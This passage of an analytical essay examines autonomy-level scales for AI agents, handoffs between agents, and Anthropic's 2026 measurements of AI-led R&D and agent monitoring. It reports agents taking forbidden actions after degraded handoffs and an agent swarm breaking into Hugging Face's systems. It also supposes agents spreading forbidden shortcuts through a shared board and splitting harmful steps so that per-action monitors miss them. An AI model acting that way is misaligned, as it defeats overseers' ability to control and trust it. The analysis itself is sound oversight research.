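This partly supports Imas and colleagues, who argue that copies of one AI model can pass on their full working state without the loss that occurs when people summarize. But an agent can read only a limited amount at once, and long records take more computation to process. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents and had successors take over. A full record of the first agent's commands and failed attempts was large and noisy, but it often reduced the total text processed because the successor had to search less.

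When Liu's agents had to list what was confirmed, what was ruled out and what was still open, they scored 1.57, slightly below their score with ordinary notes. Structured handoffs worked better in hospitals, where the doctors usually knew the facts that the I-PASS headings reminded them to mention. Liu's agents often hadn't worked out the rules yet, and the observations that might have revealed them were lost with the earlier rounds. The games are small and artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that software teams would lose the same amount.

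### Is this only a matter of interface design?

Defenders of levels can reply that handoffs depend on permits, forms, message formats and logs, which levels were not designed to rate. The evidence supports much of this. I-PASS changed how doctors talked to each other without changing how much of their work a machine did. Liu's agents improved when they could read more before writing a note, although their autonomy stayed the same.

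*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a small change to a message can restore a lost requirement. In the tests, one model identified a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval for sharing a document. Another wrote the handoff, and a third acted on it without access to the full policy. In one example, the handoff still included the approval but described it as a formality, and the third model issued a request to send the document.

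Sun and colleagues then ran 64 mostly damaged handoffs through two set-ups each. The acting model chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time, but never did when the researchers added a clear instruction to stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it and what to do in the meantime. The 85.2% isn't an estimate for ordinary work, because the researchers had created conditions that would weaken the handoffs and had told the acting model that caveats alone shouldn't stop it.

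Telling the acting model to ask a person for approval also reduced forbidden actions to zero, even though the handoffs were as damaged as before. That instruction resembles a lower level of automation, so choosing a level can limit the harm from a bad handoff without repairing the handoff. But the person asked may have to rely on the same damaged message. The experiment recorded whether the model asked but did not test whether a person would have decided correctly.

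Changing a level can also change the number of handoffs. If the company moves the release step from level 5 to level 7, the reviewing agent deploys the feature without anyone's approval and can brief the on-call engineer directly. With four handoffs instead of five, 66% of the relevant items reach her instead of 59%.

The defenders' reply is weaker if designers treat each handoff as a separate interface. Someone who tests the company's five handoffs one by one will find that each passes on 90% of the items, and may be satisfied. They would have to follow the items from the product manager to the on-call engineer to discover that 41% never arrive. On Piper Alpha, a clearer form for each permit might not have helped if nothing linked the two permits for pump A. Good interface design can link them, but the designer has to know the path the information takes, which a list of levels doesn't show.

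The software company could choose 20 facts and conditions from a real request and check which ones remain after each handoff. It should also check whether each condition still stops anyone from acting. If "wait for approval" becomes "approval is a formality", the message still mentions approval but no longer gives anyone a reason to hold up the release.

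## Can a scale describe AI agents that supervise other AI agents?

A rule such as "wait for approval" protects customers only if the approver can judge the request, and in a chain of agents the approver may be another agent. The ten-level scale doesn't cover this case, because one of the two parties it describes is always a human. Researchers have since written scales for AI agents, and in September 2026 a large AI developer used one to rate its own research work.

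### Five roles for a user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user. Their five levels take their names from the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and makes the decisions, with help from the agent on request |
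| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and works |
| 4 | Approver | Answers only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the logs and switch the agent off, but can't redirect it |

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, so an AI agent can be another agent's user while having a user of its own. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot then asks a specialized medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user.

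At the software company, this definition covers 6 of the 10 pairs of agents, which the ten-level scale leaves out. The planning agent is the user of the three coding agents, and each coding agent is a user of the reviewing agent when it submits code. In the other 4 pairs, neither agent makes a request of the other. These include the three pairs of coding agents, which may edit the same file.

The definition fits supervising agents less well. The coding agents made the request, so they are the reviewing agent's users, but it can reject their work. The five roles describe how closely a user oversees an agent, and here the agent oversees its users. The release engineer approves the change but didn't request anything, so she isn't a user. The company could count everyone who oversees an agent as a user, but the reviewing agent would then need a separate level for each overseer.

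A level also means something different when the user is an agent. Suppose the coding agents ask the planning agent before they change the customer database. This puts them at level 4, just as asking the product manager would. An outsider who knows only the level may assume that a person approves these changes, so the company should record the approver's name beside the level.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

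Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. Bradshaw and colleagues made a similar distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness. This distinction is especially useful in a system of many agents, because a company can give the same capable model different permissions in different jobs. The reviewing agent might release spelling corrections on its own but need approval before releasing anything that affects invoices.

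*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes certificates that set a maximum autonomy level for an agent with a certain model, tools and environment. An outside body would test the agent and issue the certificate, which other developers and their agents could read. If a customer's purchasing agent has a level 4 certificate, the software company can expect it to ask somebody before making a large payment, even though the company has no access to the agent's code. The developer has to renew the certificate if a new tool or environment invalidates it.

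Certificates could also help designers combine agents. Feng and colleagues expect a system of only level 1 agents to stall, because every agent waits for instructions. In a system of only level 5 agents, the agents may communicate so little that people find the system hard to steer or debug. They think a mixture, or a group of level 2 agents, should work better. These predictions are plausible, but they don't test them. Two systems with the same mixture could differ in which agent checks which.

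The proposed test for a certificate makes an agent's level depend on capability again. An evaluator first runs the agent without help and rates it level 5 if it completes enough tasks. If it doesn't, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it succeeds. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and an agent that never asks for help completes 60%. The evaluator won't rate it level 5, but once a company deploys it, it will still act alone and get 40% of its tasks wrong. Bradshaw and colleagues call this combination over-trust. The test would give the agent a lower level because it is less competent.

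### How Anthropic rated its own research

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated work instead of agents. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power.

For the first measurement, Anthropic built an index on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, AL3 means that AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", which means that it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. An AI at AL5 would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and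 build, test and deploy the solution by itself, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic rated the automation of its internal work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned each task an automation level.

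By August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. "Claude leads 26%" therefore means that another Claude model judged about a quarter of the R&D to be tasks that Claude mostly completes under a person's supervision. Anthropic's method adds up the share of work at or above a level, which avoids the mistake of averaging ranks.

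The 26% share depends on how much weight each task gets. If the 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. If tasks were weighted by the hours they take, a few long tasks could produce the same figure. Neither Raj's nor Mint's account includes the weights, so a reader can't tell whether Claude leads many small tasks or a few large ones.

The choice of judge matters too. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, so at least 64% is at AL3. If a lenient judge moved one in ten of those AL3 tasks up a level, the 26% figure would rise by more than 6 points. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. According to Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the publication, outside verification would need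 a common method and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. People could also rate a few hundred randomly chosen tasks and publish how often they agree with Claude.

### Thirty thousand agents, fifty cases

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 actions. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases go to people.

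Business Today puts the flagged transcripts at one or two in every 1,000. At that rate, the agents would produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and this process would send people about one in every one to two million. Researchers presumably also review the work of the agents they use themselves, so the 50 cases are not all the human supervision. Still, the phrase "a person supervises" doesn't specify how much of the agents' work people review.

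| Question | What AL4 includes | What the oversight figures add |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the task does AI do? | Most of it | Nothing |
| Does a person supervise? | Yes | About 50 flagged cases a week reach people |
| How many agents work at once? | Nothing | About 30,000 on one platform |
| What checks an action beforehand? | Nothing | An automated monitor checks every one |
| How often does the monitor step in? | Nothing | About once in 47,000 decisions |
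| Which agents assign work to other agents? | Nothing | Nothing |
| How many harmful actions get through? | Nothing | Nothing |

The last row is the most important for safety. Leaving false alarms aside, 21,000 blocked actions could mean that the agents attempted about 23,000 harmful ones and the monitor caught 90%, missing about 2,000. They could also mean that the agents attempted 210,000 and the monitor caught 10%, missing 189,000. The published figures would be the same in both cases. Park's summary lists what would help to settle this: the share of known misbehaviour that the monitors detect, and independent attempts to get past them.

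The monitor would also be hard to place on the scale by Feng and colleagues. It at least does a supervising agent's job, but it requests nothing from the 30,000 agents whose actions it can stop. Those agents could all move from level 3 to level 4 without any change in the monitor, and the company could switch the monitor off without changing any agent's level.

### An outside assessment with most of the evidence removed

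Two months later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its own view of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on staff interviews and internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey as evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

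In its new assessment, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Globaia's summary, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by helping researchers. It concludes that AI alone can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

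METR's estimate is consistent with an index that places nothing at AL5 and most of the work at AL3. It doesn't verify the 26%, because the index measures who does the work and METR estimated how fast the models improve.

Readers also have little of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. METR adds that much of this evidence allowed several interpretations. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

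That is a serious reason, since a complete description of how the company's people and agents work together could be dangerous to publish. It also helps explain why a company might prefer to release a single percentage. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the steps that hold up the rest of the work. Without it, outsiders can't easily work out how the ratings of separate tasks relate to the pace of the whole company.

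### Adding up tasks

Epoch AI has proposed a list of the tasks that make up AI research, drawn from published literature and brainstorming. The first version has more than sixty tasks in six categories, and Epoch's researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they think current AI automates it. They hope to track figures such as the share of tasks that AI has automated. They present the list as a first attempt and ask readers to report tasks they have missed or described wrongly.

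Anyone who turns such a list into one figure has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Suppose the software company wants to know how much of the work on the invoice feature AI leads, and a judge rates everything its five agents do as AL4. A person working without AI would need 48 hours in total: 2 for the request, 4 for the plan, 30 for the code, 6 for the review, 1 for the approval and 5 for repairs. The agents do the 40 hours of planning, coding and reviewing.

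| How the company counts | Share that AI leads |
|---|---|
| The whole feature is one task | 100% |
| One task for each of the eight parties | 5 of 8, or 63% |
| Six tasks: request, plan, code, review, approval, repair | 3 of 6, or 50% |
| Hours that a person would need without AI | 40 of 48, or 83% |
| Hours that people now spend on the feature | 0% |

Each figure is correct but measures something different. The last is zero because people now spend time only on the tasks they lead themselves. None of the figures shows whether the release engineer depends on the reviewing agent's summary, so in any row, the company could have either 4 or 20 faulty releases per 1,000.

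Splitting up the work also creates a problem for the definition of AL4. A person supervises the feature as a whole, but the coding agents get their instructions from the planning agent, and the reviewing agent checks their code. A judge who rates the coding by itself might call it AL4 because a person approves the result later, or AL5 because no person takes part in that step. The scale needs a rule for this case before two companies can compare their figures.

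Work records can also leave out tasks. The lead developer whom the planning agent replaced used to ask his questions aloud, so an index built from Slack messages wouldn't show that they had stopped.

Even a perfect list of tasks wouldn't determine how fast the organization works. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

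times as fast, provided that the steps follow one another. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to estimate the benefit of speeding up part of a program. Suppose AI speeds up 90% of a company's work. To double the pace of the whole, that 90% has to go 2.25 times as fast. If it went 100 times as fast, the whole would still go only about 9 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 10%. An automation level contains neither *s* nor the order of the steps.

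According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produced so much code at Anthropic that human review became the constraint. A new coding agent might then raise the share of work AI leads without getting anything finished sooner. Reviewers might respond by checking less, which would speed up the work but let more faults through.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, argues that benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks, while tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, and the goal may change along the way. An index built from real work records is better in this respect because its tasks come from a real organization. But when a judge rates each task separately, the result omits the connections between them.

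### Agents that act as a group

Rating agents separately also leaves out what they do as a group. According to Park's summary, a swarm of agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. In August 2026, METR published a short investigation of how these agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

Suppose in another test, an evaluator intends 1,000 agents to work separately, but they find a message board they can all read and write to. The evaluator could rate each agent correctly and still have no place to record the board. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, an agent that answers another's request gains a new user, but a certificate issued beforehand wouldn't list that user. The board also changes the agents' environment, which would be a reason to renew a certificate, but only if somebody knew about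 the board.

Contact between agents can spread the use of a forbidden shortcut. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering one, independently of the others. If they are isolated, on average one agent will use it. If they share what they find and all of them copy it, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that at least one discovers the shortcut and all 1,000 use it. The average number of agents using it rises from 1 to about 630. Because each agent is still as likely as before to discover the shortcut by itself, an evaluator who tests the agents one at a time would see no difference.

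The other descriptions might not reveal the board either. People build control diagrams and interdependence tables from the connections they know about, and this evaluator believes there are none. But an analyst using STPA could write "the agents must not exchange information" as a constraint, and would then have to ask what feedback would show a violation. Someone who followed the actual messages, as Hutchins followed bearings around a ship, would find the board directly.

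Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic has concluded from its monitoring that individual agents rarely misbehave. This is less reassuring about groups of agents, because steps that are harmless separately can cause harm together. At the software company, one coding agent might label a failing test "outdated", and another, with standing permission to delete outdated tests, might delete it. A monitor that judges each action separately could allow both, and the company would lose the test that would have caught the billing mistake. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitoring should also catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, but the share of blocked actions doesn't measure how well it does so.

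### What a trend needs

People who favour an index can accept all of this and still defend it. A government can learn from the unemployment rate that jobs are disappearing, even though the rate doesn't describe any single employer. Similarly, a rise from less than 1% to 26% in six months is a strong sign that work inside Anthropic has changed, even if the exact figure depends on the weights and the judge. A judge that was equally lenient in both months would have inflated both figures, so leniency alone is unlikely to explain the rise. If other AI developers published the same index, the public would learn more from it than from announcements about individual models.

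The index also doesn't have to be the only measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a summary of proposed measurements, says that none tracks automation perfectly but argues that several can make up for each other's weaknesses. Examples include how researchers spend their time and how a company divides its R&D spending between equipment and staff. Anthropic followed this approach when it published its oversight figures alongside the index.

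This is a good defence of the index as a warning sign, provided the method stays the same. If the software company counts one task per party and merges its three coding agents into one, the share of tasks that AI leads falls from 63% to 50%, although people do the same work as before. A fixed task list prevents such false changes but goes out of date as new work appears, such as investigating the monitor's alarms. Statistical offices have the same problem with the list of goods in a price index. They calculate the index for one period with both the old and new lists, then join the two series. An AI developer could do the same.

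The trend becomes harder to interpret near the top of the scale, because work stays at AL4 as long as a person supervises it, whether that person reads every result or one in a thousand. Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours a week supervising agents whose work is all at AL4. If she supervises 5 agents this year and 500 next year, her weekly time for each agent falls from 8 hours to less than 5 minutes, but the index doesn't change.
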